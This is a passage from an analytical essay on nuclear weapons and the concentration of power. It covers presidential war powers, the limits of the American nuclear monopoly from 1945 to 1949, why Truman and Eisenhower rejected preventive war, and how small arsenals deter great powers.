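Other causes could explain much of what Wills and Scarry describe. Coffey (2011), who reviewed *Bomb Power*, quoted Alexander Hamilton's observation from the 1780s that war by its nature strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'*, also doubted the link between the bomb and executive power, and listed factual errors in the book's opening pages. At Wills's talk, an audience member suggested that presidents had been gaining power since the late nineteenth century, when the United States became a global power. Wills answered that the earlier growth concerned domestic affairs, whereas the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Council and the clearance system were new.

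They were new, but a long rivalry with the Soviet Union might have produced them even without the bomb. Official secrecy does not depend on nuclear weapons either, since Britain passed a sweeping Official Secrets Act in 1911.

Presidents' legal arguments also suggest that the bomb is not the main source of their war power. According to *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, the executive branch's view of its constitutional powers gives presidents wide freedom to attack much weaker opponents, but is likely to constrain them more in a conflict with a major power. If presidential war power came mainly from the need for instant nuclear decisions, one would expect presidents to have more freedom against a major power than against a weak opponent.

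The war with Iran shows how hard it is to separate the causes. President Trump ordered an attack in February 2026 without approval from Congress (Mascaro 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*). By late June both chambers had voted to end the conflict (Murray 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). The following month Finucane and Bridgeman accused Trump of defying Congress (2026, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*). Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the need to answer a nuclear attack within minutes cannot justify bypassing Congress. Wills could say that presidents got into the habit of bypassing Congress with Korea, while a critic could say that they no longer need the bomb as an excuse and may never have needed it.

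The argument is strongest on the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which has no counterpart in earlier wars. But the need for speed justifies only part of that authority. A president must act quickly to retaliate against incoming missiles, but one who wants to strike first may have days or weeks to consult Congress and still does not have to. In 2017 members of Congress introduced bills to require a declaration of war before any first use. A committee then considered limits on the president's authority for the first time in over forty years but agreed on nothing, according to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, thought that the end of the Cold War should allow a more deliberative process that still preserved deterrence. If so, Congress could take back some of this power without abolishing the bomb, though Wills thought abolition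 was probably the only remedy.

### Different relations, different effects

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about different relationships. Waltz and Gallois wrote mainly about confrontations between nuclear-armed states, where the bomb can equalize power, provided the weaker side's weapons can survive an attack. But more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a protector have no such deterrent. They can still win a guerrilla war against a nuclear power, as Vietnam did, but they cannot threaten its cities. The bomb also concentrates power between a government and its citizens, whether the country is strong or weak, because it leaves an enormous decision to very few people.

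A single arsenal can have all of these effects. North Korea's arsenal makes an American invasion much riskier, which reduces the inequality of power between the two countries. It also makes South Korea and Japan more dependent on American protection, and makes any foreign army less likely to remove the government that rules North Koreans.

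## What the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 could do

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. If the bomb concentrates power, the effect should be clearest in those four years, because no rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But for most of that time the United States had very few bombs and would have struggled to deliver them.

### How many bombs existed

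Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the American stockpile at 2 warheads in 1945 and 170 in 1949. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher numbers for every year.

| Year | Avey | NRDC, end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | – | 369 |

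The date of the count probably explains most of the difference. Avey's figures for 1946 and 1947 match the end-of-June figures in Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, and the stockpile was growing so fast that a count taken six months later would be much higher. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States probably had about 200. The 170 warheads in Avey's count for that year had a combined yield of about 4.2 megatons, less than half that of the first thermonuclear test three years later.

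Some accounts put the American stockpile in 1947 at only about seven bombs. That figure is for April, and it counts sets of parts. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how President Truman learned of the situation. The commission, a civilian agency, had taken over the bomb program from the army in January. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, brought Truman a report on 3 April. The commissioners had left the number of bombs blank because they thought it too secret to write down, and Lilienthal told Truman the figure when Truman reached the blank. Truman looked shocked. He then read that the country had no assembled bombs. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements.

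Some parts were also scarce. Norris and colleagues mention the high-explosive castings that crush the bomb's core and the initiators that supply the first neutrons. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, were in poor condition. Most of the uranium ore came from one mine in the Belgian Congo, and the United States had to share it with Britain. The base near Albuquerque where technicians sorted and tested bomb components consisted largely of ramshackle wooden buildings left over from the war.

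Very few people knew how many bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Military planners were often no better informed. *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the planners who wrote an early plan for war with the Soviet Union assumed they would have a large number of bombs at once, when the country had nine.

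### Getting a bomb to its target

Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime, so the air force would have needed his approval to collect them. In September 1948 he approved a policy that required the military to be ready to use atomic weapons, but he kept the final decision on using them for himself.

In 1948, according to Avey, a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble a bomb, and the available crews could prepare only two bombs a day. At that rate, they would have needed 25 days to prepare a stockpile of 50.

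Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bombs, all of them modified B-29s belonging to one bomb group in Roswell, New Mexico. They lacked the range to attack the Soviet Union from the United States, so they would have had to move to bases abroad, mainly in Britain. The B-36, which entered service in June 1948, could reach Soviet targets from American bases by flying over the Arctic, but the air force had few of them at first and little experience flying them.

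The crews also lacked good maps and photographs of their targets. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and much of its industry lay far inland. Under Trojan, the American plan for an air attack in 1949, bombers were to strike 70 cities in about a month. The air force thought it knew enough to attack 30 of them straight away, but reconnaissance aircraft would have to photograph the other 40 after the war started.

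Even with good maps, crews might have missed their targets. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber force, in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Over 303 bombing runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, almost two miles.

In 1950 the bomber command assumed that a bomb would destroy a target within 5,000 feet. With LeMay's figure of 10,100 feet for the circular error probable, only about 16 percent of bombs would have landed that close. This estimate assumes that misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell-curve pattern, so that the chance of a bomb landing within a distance *R* is 1 − 2^(−*R*²/*C*²), where *C* is the circular error probable.

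But accuracy improved quickly. Strategic Air Command (1950) told air force commanders in April that crews were now missing by about 2,500 feet on their first run at a target. It blamed the earlier errors on faulty technique, poor preparation and inexperience at high altitude, and had begun giving selected crews special training. With an error of 2,500 feet, the formula gives a 94 percent chance of landing close enough, so each bomb that reached the target area was worth about six of LeMay's. But these were practice runs over American cities, and nobody was shooting at the bombers.

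### What the planners wanted

In September 1945, within two weeks of Japan's formal surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent the head of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, an estimate of how many bombs the country needed. Norstad asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. The smaller number was for attacking 15 Soviet cities and the larger for attacking 66, at about three bombs per city. Both totals included 20 bombs for enemy bases and choke points such as the Suez Canal.

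This came to 59 bombs for the smaller attack and 224 for the larger. The planners then roughly doubled both numbers because they expected only 48 percent of the bombs to be effective. Enemy fighters would shoot down some of the bombers, others would break down or miss, and some bombs would fail to explode.

Groves replied that the request was excessive. He thought the planners were underestimating the bomb, since Hiroshima had stopped functioning as a city even though parts of it were still standing. He didn't object to destroying Soviet cities.

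On the figures above, the stockpile passed Norstad's minimum in the first half of 1949, just before the monopoly ended, and his preferred number during 1951. The United States did not have 5,000 warheads, the number of bombs in the Yale group's example, until 1957.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned attack on 70 cities would achieve. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the air force. The committee answered in May 1949 in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949).

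The committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target area. It also assumed an error of 3,000 feet, far better than LeMay's crews had managed a few months earlier. On these generous assumptions, it expected the attack to:

- kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million, out of 28 million living in the 70 cities;
- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently;
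- do much more damage to some industries, including 60 to 75 percent of oil refining and at least 70 percent of the production of high-grade aviation fuel.

Harmon and his colleagues did not think the bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender. They expected it to make most Soviet citizens more united and more willing to fight, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreigners. They also did not expect it to seriously hinder the Red Army's first advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, because Soviet forces would start with enough tanks, ammunition and fuel. Those forces would weaken only later, as their fuel ran out and factories could not replace what they had lost.

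Recent history supported the committee's doubts. Germany had increased its production of essential war materials under Allied bombing until the attacks became overwhelming in 1944. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany and still won. But neither country had suffered so much damage in a single month, and the committee thought the Soviet Union would have great difficulty recovering. The Joint Chiefs generally accepted the committee's conclusions but warned that nobody could confidently predict the psychological effects.

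Some bombs would certainly have failed to reach their targets. If only half had arrived, close to what Norstad had assumed in 1945, Harmon and colleagues estimated that deaths would have fallen to about 1.5 million and the damaged area by half.

The committee also had too little intelligence on the Soviet nuclear program to recommend aiming any bombs at it, and no evidence that bombs dropped on the 70 cities would destroy much of it by chance. So three months before the first Soviet test, the United States could not count on preserving its monopoly by bombing Soviet nuclear plants.

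The committee still thought the bomb was useful. It called atomic attack the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war effort, expected it to save many Allied lives in the fighting that followed, and recommended being ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. But it thought that even with this powerful addition, the Allies would still have to fight a long war with armies, navies and conventional bombers.

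### Offtackle: losing Western Europe first

The Soviet Union could not threaten American cities during the monopoly, but its army could threaten America's allies. It had about 175 divisions, including 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe beyond Soviet borders. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster about ten divisions to meet an attack. American officials thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months. Avey accepts that some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but still concludes that Western armies could not have held.

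The Joint Chiefs adopted a plan called Offtackle in December 1949, a few months after the Soviet test, and kept it for two years. Holloway describes the war the planners expected in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The Soviet Union would attack in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would bomb Britain. American atomic bombing would not stop these offensives. The Allies would be too weak to defend Western Europe, so they would try to hold Britain and North Africa, as they had in 1942. They would then bomb the Soviet Union, build up their forces and fight their way back onto the continent, where campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the war.

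The plan was bleak partly because of money. Condit (1996), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, an official history, explains that Truman and Congress would not pay for forces large enough to hold the Soviet Union back, so the Joint Chiefs had to fit their strategy to the forces they had. Offtackle shows that the military did not expect atomic bombs alone to defend Europe. It doesn't show that the United States was incapable of defending Europe, because Truman could have chosen to buy a bigger army. Holloway concludes from the limited evidence available that Soviet planners in 1950 imagined much the same war, in which American bombing failed to defeat the Soviet Union and the Soviet army pushed the Western powers out of Europe.

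The air attack also depended on Britain. According to Strategic Air Command's 1950 briefing, the first strike would come six days after the emergency began, with 201 bombers flying from Britain and 10 B-36s from North America to attack 32 target areas. Most of the bombers would carry no atomic bombs and would accompany the ones that did, jamming radar and giving Soviet defenders more aircraft to deal with. If the British bases survived, the command planned to attack all 123 targets within 30 days.

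Three of those eight bases had runways too short for B-29s. The bases' only anti-aircraft defense was a few heavy machine guns. The command had no fighters that could escort the bombers to their targets, and it rated its radar jamming as only about 35 percent effective. To use its atomic bombs, the United States therefore had to protect airfields close to the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union did not yet have such bombs in any quantity.

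### A monopoly without enough bombs

While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it could have used them to kill millions of people and cripple Soviet oil refining. But it had too few bombs, and too few ways to deliver them, to decide a war with a large conventional power. The bombs could not have kept the Red Army out of Western Europe, and American officers did not expect them to force a quick surrender.

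Because the American arsenal was small, this period is weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that nuclear weapons concentrate power. If the United States failed to dominate the world in these years, the reason could be that a nuclear monopoly gives little power over other countries, or that the United States had too few bombs. The small arsenal cannot explain everything, since even a few bombs could have done terrible harm to a country unable to retaliate. How far Soviet leaders gave way in disputes with Washington also depended on their own view of the danger.

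By 1950 the United States could deliver a much heavier attack. Strategic Air Command had 512 bombers that April, and half could carry atomic bombs. Two years earlier, only 30 to 35 aircraft could. It also had six bomb assembly teams, much better accuracy and several times as many bombs. But it still had usable information on only 60 of its 123 targets.

The improvement came just as the monopoly ended, though the Soviet Union took time to catch up. It did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949 or for a third until the end of December. In April 1950 American officials warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States within four or five years. The United States therefore had a larger advantage in usable weapons in the first years after the monopoly than at any time during it.

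A longer monopoly might have been much more powerful. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb. If it had taken only ten, the United States might have had about 3,000 warheads before facing a nuclear rival, judging by NRDC's figure for the end of 1955. Some would have been thermonuclear. With an arsenal that size, the air force could have attacked Soviet airfields, railways and supply depots as well as cities, and might have stopped an invasion of Western Europe before it got far.

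But the United States built so many partly because it had lost its monopoly. The Soviet test spurred the hydrogen bomb program, and the Korean War greatly increased military spending. Without the test and the war, Truman might have kept budgets tight and the stockpile might have grown more slowly, but it would still have grown because better designs were already on the way. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested a new kind of core that got 75 percent more yield from the same amount of fissile material, and in March 1949 it began making its first mass-produced bomb.

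Even several thousand bombs would not have achieved everything the United States wanted from a war. Its official aims, which Harmon and colleagues set out in an appendix, included ending Soviet domination of other countries and ensuring that no government left in Russia had enough military power to wage an aggressive war. Bombing could have destroyed much of that power, but the United States would probably have needed inspectors, troops, or a standing threat to bomb again to keep a hostile government from rebuilding it.

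## Why the United States did not impose a settlement

During the four years of the American monopoly, President Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack, either to force Stalin out of Eastern Europe or to make him abandon the Soviet bomb program. The shortage of bombs explains some of this restraint, but other reasons must have mattered too. Neither Truman nor his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, attacked the Soviet Union or gave it an ultimatum in the early 1950s, when the United States had many more bombs and the Soviet Union still had few.

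### What the bomb gained in negotiations

American officials hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. In September 1945 the wartime allies' foreign ministers met in London to discuss the postwar settlement. According to the online encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at a reception there that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov answered with jokes and took a hard line in the talks, which ended without agreement. Holloway reports that Stalin called this hard line a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness." In November Byrnes publicly denied that the United States was using the bomb as a diplomatic threat.

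Stalin gave way more readily when he was asking for something new. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes several cases. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet military ordered its ships and aircraft to stay away from the northern island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946, but left by May after Iran appealed to Washington and the United Nations. In August 1946 Stalin pressed Turkey to share control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Turkey refused, with American and British support, and he dropped the demand.

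None of these retreats followed an explicit nuclear threat. Stalin stopped seeking new positions but kept nearly everything his army had won in Europe. The withdrawal from Iran looks most like successful compellence, but Stalin had already agreed to leave.

The bomb played a more visible part in the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. They supplied the city by air. In July the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. Avey and Holloway both found that these planes could not carry atomic bombs, though American Foreign Relations suggests that they may have been able to.

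Avey thinks the Soviet government probably knew this. Its behavior did not change when the bombers arrived, and it had been careful from the start. Soviet officials let food and coal from their own zone reach West Berlin, did not jam the radars that guided the airlift, and kept working with Western officers at the air traffic center. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. He had failed to prevent a West German state, and his government accepted an obligation to keep the land routes open. The West won mainly because of the airlift, though fear of nuclear war may help explain why Stalin didn't attack the planes.

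### Stubborn in talks, careful with force

Holloway emphasizes that the bomb made Stalin less willing to compromise, because a concession might look like fear and invite further demands, while Avey emphasizes that it made him avoid war. The two findings are compatible, and Avey quotes Holloway in support of both. Stalin risked little by refusing to sign a treaty as long as Truman did not threaten to attack. Shooting down an American transport plane could have started a war in which he expected the United States to use atomic bombs.

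Stalin's private remarks support this reading. He told his scientists that Hiroshima had upset the balance and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. In 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. In public, however, he said that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. Avey argues that Stalin played down the danger to discourage American blackmail, not because he doubted it.

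However, Avey found little direct evidence that the bomb affected Soviet decisions during the Berlin crisis itself. Stalin had other reasons to avoid war. The Soviet Union was still recovering from the German invasion, and the United States had a much larger economy that Soviet forces could hardly reach.

The bomb therefore seems to have worked better for deterrence than for compellence, even when only one side had it. But American officials never tried the strongest form of compellence, an ultimatum. Stalin resisted hints, jokes and the deployment of bombers without atomic bombs, but that is weak evidence of how he would have responded to an explicit threat.

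### An offer to give up the monopoly

Truman also offered to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the State Department's second-ranking official, released a plan drafted by David Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and other advisers. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a plant that made reactor fuel could also make bomb material. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant able to produce fissile material. Any country that built such a plant for itself would be breaking the agreement, so nobody would have to guess its intentions.

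Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no country could veto the punishment. This broke an agreement from the previous December that the UN's atomic commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months, but he offered no inspections.

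Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own program. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm and trust that nobody was building bombs in secret, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on those terms.

The dispute over the veto got much of the attention, but removing it might not have saved the plan. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have stopped it only by risking war, whatever the voting rules. Stalin had also started a crash bomb program two weeks after Hiroshima and had little reason to accept a permanent American head start in knowledge.

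The UN commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The negotiations may help explain why Truman did not try coercion in 1946, but they cannot explain why he did not try it during the remaining two and a half years of the American nuclear monopoly.

### How long the monopoly was supposed to last

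A government that expects to keep a monopoly for twenty years has less reason to hurry. The historian Michael Gordin collected American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, and his *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains why most overestimated how long it would take.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years, at a normal peacetime pace |
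| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps in 6 years |
| General Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In about 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | In at least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet test of August 1949 came before any of these dates. American Foreign Relations puts the error at fifteen years, but that figure fits only Groves's longest estimate.

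People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could build an atomic industry. He was right that these were the main obstacles. But uranium turned out to be fairly common, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Soviet spies also supplied details of the American design, and Groves seems to have left espionage out of his estimates.

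Gordin adds that forecasters often failed to specify what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People who predicted five years in 1945 were still predicting five years in 1947, so the expected date kept moving later.

These forecasts may have encouraged patience at first. But by September 1948 the CIA had told the secretary of defense that a Soviet test was possible within two years and likely within five. Truman did not respond by pressing Stalin harder, and he issued no ultimatum after the Soviets tested a bomb, when he knew the American advantage would shrink. Overconfidence about the monopoly was therefore not the main reason for his restraint.

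### Who wanted to use the advantage

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, was one of the best-known advocates of coercion. In the years after Hiroshima, he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and be prepared to fight if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give in. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, but admitted it in a 1959 television interview.

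Several American officers and officials went further. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their reasoning to the belief that defenders could not stop bombers in flight and so could protect themselves only by destroying the bombers first. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war in a classified memo in April 1948.

A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reached a similar conclusion in December 1947. Its members wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. They also proposed a law that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put brackets around these passages so that Truman would consider them carefully, and noted that the decision was political. Truman did not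 adopt the idea, and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The most prominent public calls for war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing even to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." The administration disowned his remarks. Soon afterward General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview. He had long argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so attacking that force is self-defense. The air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed Anderson from his post.

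Gentile thinks preventive war suited the way American planners expected to win. That is probably true of air force doctrine, but not everyone who wanted to strike first wanted a preventive war. A state starts a preventive war because an enemy may become more dangerous later, whereas it launches a preemptive attack because the enemy is about to strike. The Bikini board's language blurred this distinction. Brodie later wrote that before 1950 preventive war was a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

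### Why NSC 68 rejected preventive war

The Soviet test prompted Truman to order a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the team that produced *NSC 68* in April 1950. The team took the case for preventive war seriously. Supporters of such a war said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West in every way that suited it, and that democracies might never mobilize fully except in wartime. Nitze's team called the second point a powerful argument in the light of history.

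NSC 68 still rejected preventive war, first on military grounds. It estimated that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not make the Soviet government surrender. The Red Army could still take most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would destroy Western Europe's free institutions. The Harmon committee had reached a similar judgment a year earlier.

The weakness of American ground forces made this danger worse. In the nine months after the war, the army shrank from more than eight million soldiers to fewer than two million. By 1948 American combat forces in Germany amounted to about two divisions, which were busy with occupation duty.

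Nitze's team also thought that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive" even if the public supported the war. Many Western Europeans would doubt that the war was just, especially after Soviet troops had occupied their countries, and a stable peace would be harder to build. The team considered these objections strong enough to rule out any attack except a counterattack against one already on its way or imminent, which left room for preemption.

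The United States needed its allies' cooperation as well as their moral support. Its bombers depended on British bases, and a wartime agreement barred it from using atomic bombs without British consent until Britain gave up this veto in December 1947. British opinion still mattered after that. When Truman suggested in November 1950 that he might use the bomb in Korea, Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to seek reassurance.

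Nitze's team warned, in a passage on what might follow a policy of isolation, that even a successful surprise attack would leave the United States with appalling tasks in restoring order. They did not want to occupy and run the whole Soviet Union. Their war aims excluded unconditional surrender and the subjugation of the Russian people, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. But they did not explain what would count as success in such a war. Nitze tried to answer that question in another paper, NSC-79, and never finished it.

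NSC 68 says much less about coercion by threat alone than about war. It states as fact that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to get acceptable agreements, but it does not explain why at length. Since it gives a detailed military objection to war, this suggests that unwillingness was a larger obstacle to threats than to war.

The 1950 policy paper NSC 68 proposed using the American nuclear lead to discourage Soviet aggression while the United States and its allies rebuilt their conventional forces and economies. It predicted that the danger would become acute in 1954, when the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a disastrous attack. Truman held back at first because of the cost, but approved the policy after the Korean War began.

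### The argument after 1949

The Soviet test made the case for preventive war more urgent, because the United States still had an advantage but could expect to lose it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* covers the debate up to 1954. The title refers to American nuclear superiority, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew.

President Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war seriously. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about the cost of staying ready for war indefinitely. If that cost became too great, he wrote, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear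 force became a serious menace. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and his administration's basic security policy ruled out preventive war around the end of 1954.

Scholars disagree about how close this came to being a real option. In a later book, Trachtenberg argued that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many of them had realized. Betts, reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), praised Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind, but thought he paid too little attention to the difference between preventive war and preemption. The documents show that senior people discussed preventive war for years, but not that either president came close to ordering one.

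In *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"*, Silverstone (2009) gives more weight to moral and political restraint, arguing that American leaders regarded preventive war as aggression and feared that starting one would encourage other countries to do the same. In early 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan, Eisenhower refused requests from Dulles and his military advisers to attack bases in southern China. He told Dulles that a country must often accept a heavy military disadvantage to avoid being the aggressor. China had no nuclear weapons then, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain the refusal, though fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union might.

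### Would another monopolist have acted differently?

Some of the restraints came from American choices. Another government might have kept a large army in Europe, built bombs faster, or cared less about its voters and allies. If Stalin had held the monopoly, he would not have faced elections or a free press.

But even a dictator might have worried about foreign opinion. Silverstone notes that Mao Zedong, who valued offensive military action, thought that striking first without provocation would win the enemy the world's sympathy. Other leaders have been willing to accept foreign disapproval when the military task was easier. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007, but it knew where those buildings were. The Harmon committee did not know enough about the Soviet nuclear program to recommend attacking it.

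Any monopolist would also have found it hard to turn destruction into lasting control. To keep the monopoly, the United States needed to know that nobody in the Soviet Union was secretly making fissile material. Nitze's team thought that reliable controls would require opening the country so widely that the Soviet system would have to change. Stalin therefore had strong reasons to refuse the concession that mattered most to Washington. On other issues, such as Eastern Europe, he had more at stake than the Americans did, so he had reason to doubt that they would start an atomic war if he refused.

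The Red Army had a hold over Western Europe partly because the United States had demobilized. But even with a nuclear monopoly and a larger army, the United States would have faced a long war against a huge country unless it had enough bombs to stop Soviet forces from moving.

Soviet records of how Stalin planned to answer an ultimatum would help show which restraints mattered most. If he had privately decided to make large concessions once a threat became explicit, American reluctance was the main obstacle, and a bolder monopolist could have gained a great deal. But even a ruthless monopolist would have needed a much larger arsenal if Stalin had decided to fight on after losing dozens of cities. This remains uncertain because Avey had few Soviet documents and relied heavily on American ones.

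The early 1950s offer a partial test of whether a shortage of bombs was all that held Washington back. The American stockpile grew several times over, while the Red Army remained strong in Europe and allied governments still opposed using the bomb. The United States issued no ultimatum and did not attack, so Truman would probably have held back in 1948 even with several hundred bombs. The test is only partial because the Soviet Union was building its own arsenal in those years, and fear of retaliation was growing as the American shortage eased. A cleaner test would need a monopolist with a large arsenal and no rival close behind, and no country has ever been in that position.

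## How small arsenals deter great powers

By the end of 1964, four countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons. Three of them, Britain, France and China, could not hope to match either superpower, so they had to work out how small a force would still deter one.

### How much damage is enough

American officials made the most detailed estimates, though for a much larger arsenal. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office calculated what American retaliation for a Soviet attack would do to the Soviet Union. Alain Enthoven, who ran the office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the results in a table in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The table counts only warheads that reach their targets, each with the destructive power of one megaton.

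| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry, and the next 100 would add 13 percentage points. Going from 400 to 1,600 would add only one more point. Deaths would keep rising, but each extra warhead would kill fewer people because the largest cities would be hit first. Each of the first 100 warheads would kill about 370,000 people, and each one beyond 800 would kill about 25,000.

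About 200 warheads would meet the lower end of McNamara's standard for unacceptable damage. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Enthoven and Smith called that standard a judgment by the secretary of defense that the president and Congress had accepted. They also observed that damage beyond these levels grew slowly compared with its cost. The table is therefore a good guide to when more warheads add little destruction, but it doesn't show how much destruction Soviet leaders would have accepted.

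The death estimates are probably too low. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, noted that they seem to leave out radioactive fallout and the effects of economic collapse. Soviet leaders received a grimmer estimate during a 1972 exercise: an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of industry, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). A Soviet general later recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, and asked whether it was really only an exercise. This is one man's recollection, but it fits Bundy's view of how leaders think about nuclear war better than the idea that they work from a table of acceptable losses.

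Some American officials thought a much smaller arsenal would deter the Soviet Union. In 1958 Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, argued that a tenth of the existing weapons would be enough if they were aimed at the largest Soviet cities, according to Sandia's *US Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2001). Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, thought 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. Fewer than 15 submarines could carry that many, but Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* reports that he wanted 45, with 29 always at sea, so that enough would survive a Soviet attack.

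RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* questioned even this kind of reasoning, arguing that many missiles in hardened silos would not guarantee enough retaliation. It also made Wohlstetter's point that desperate leaders might accept ten million deaths if they expected to lose many more by waiting. That point applies less to a great power deciding whether to attack a small one that would otherwise leave it alone.

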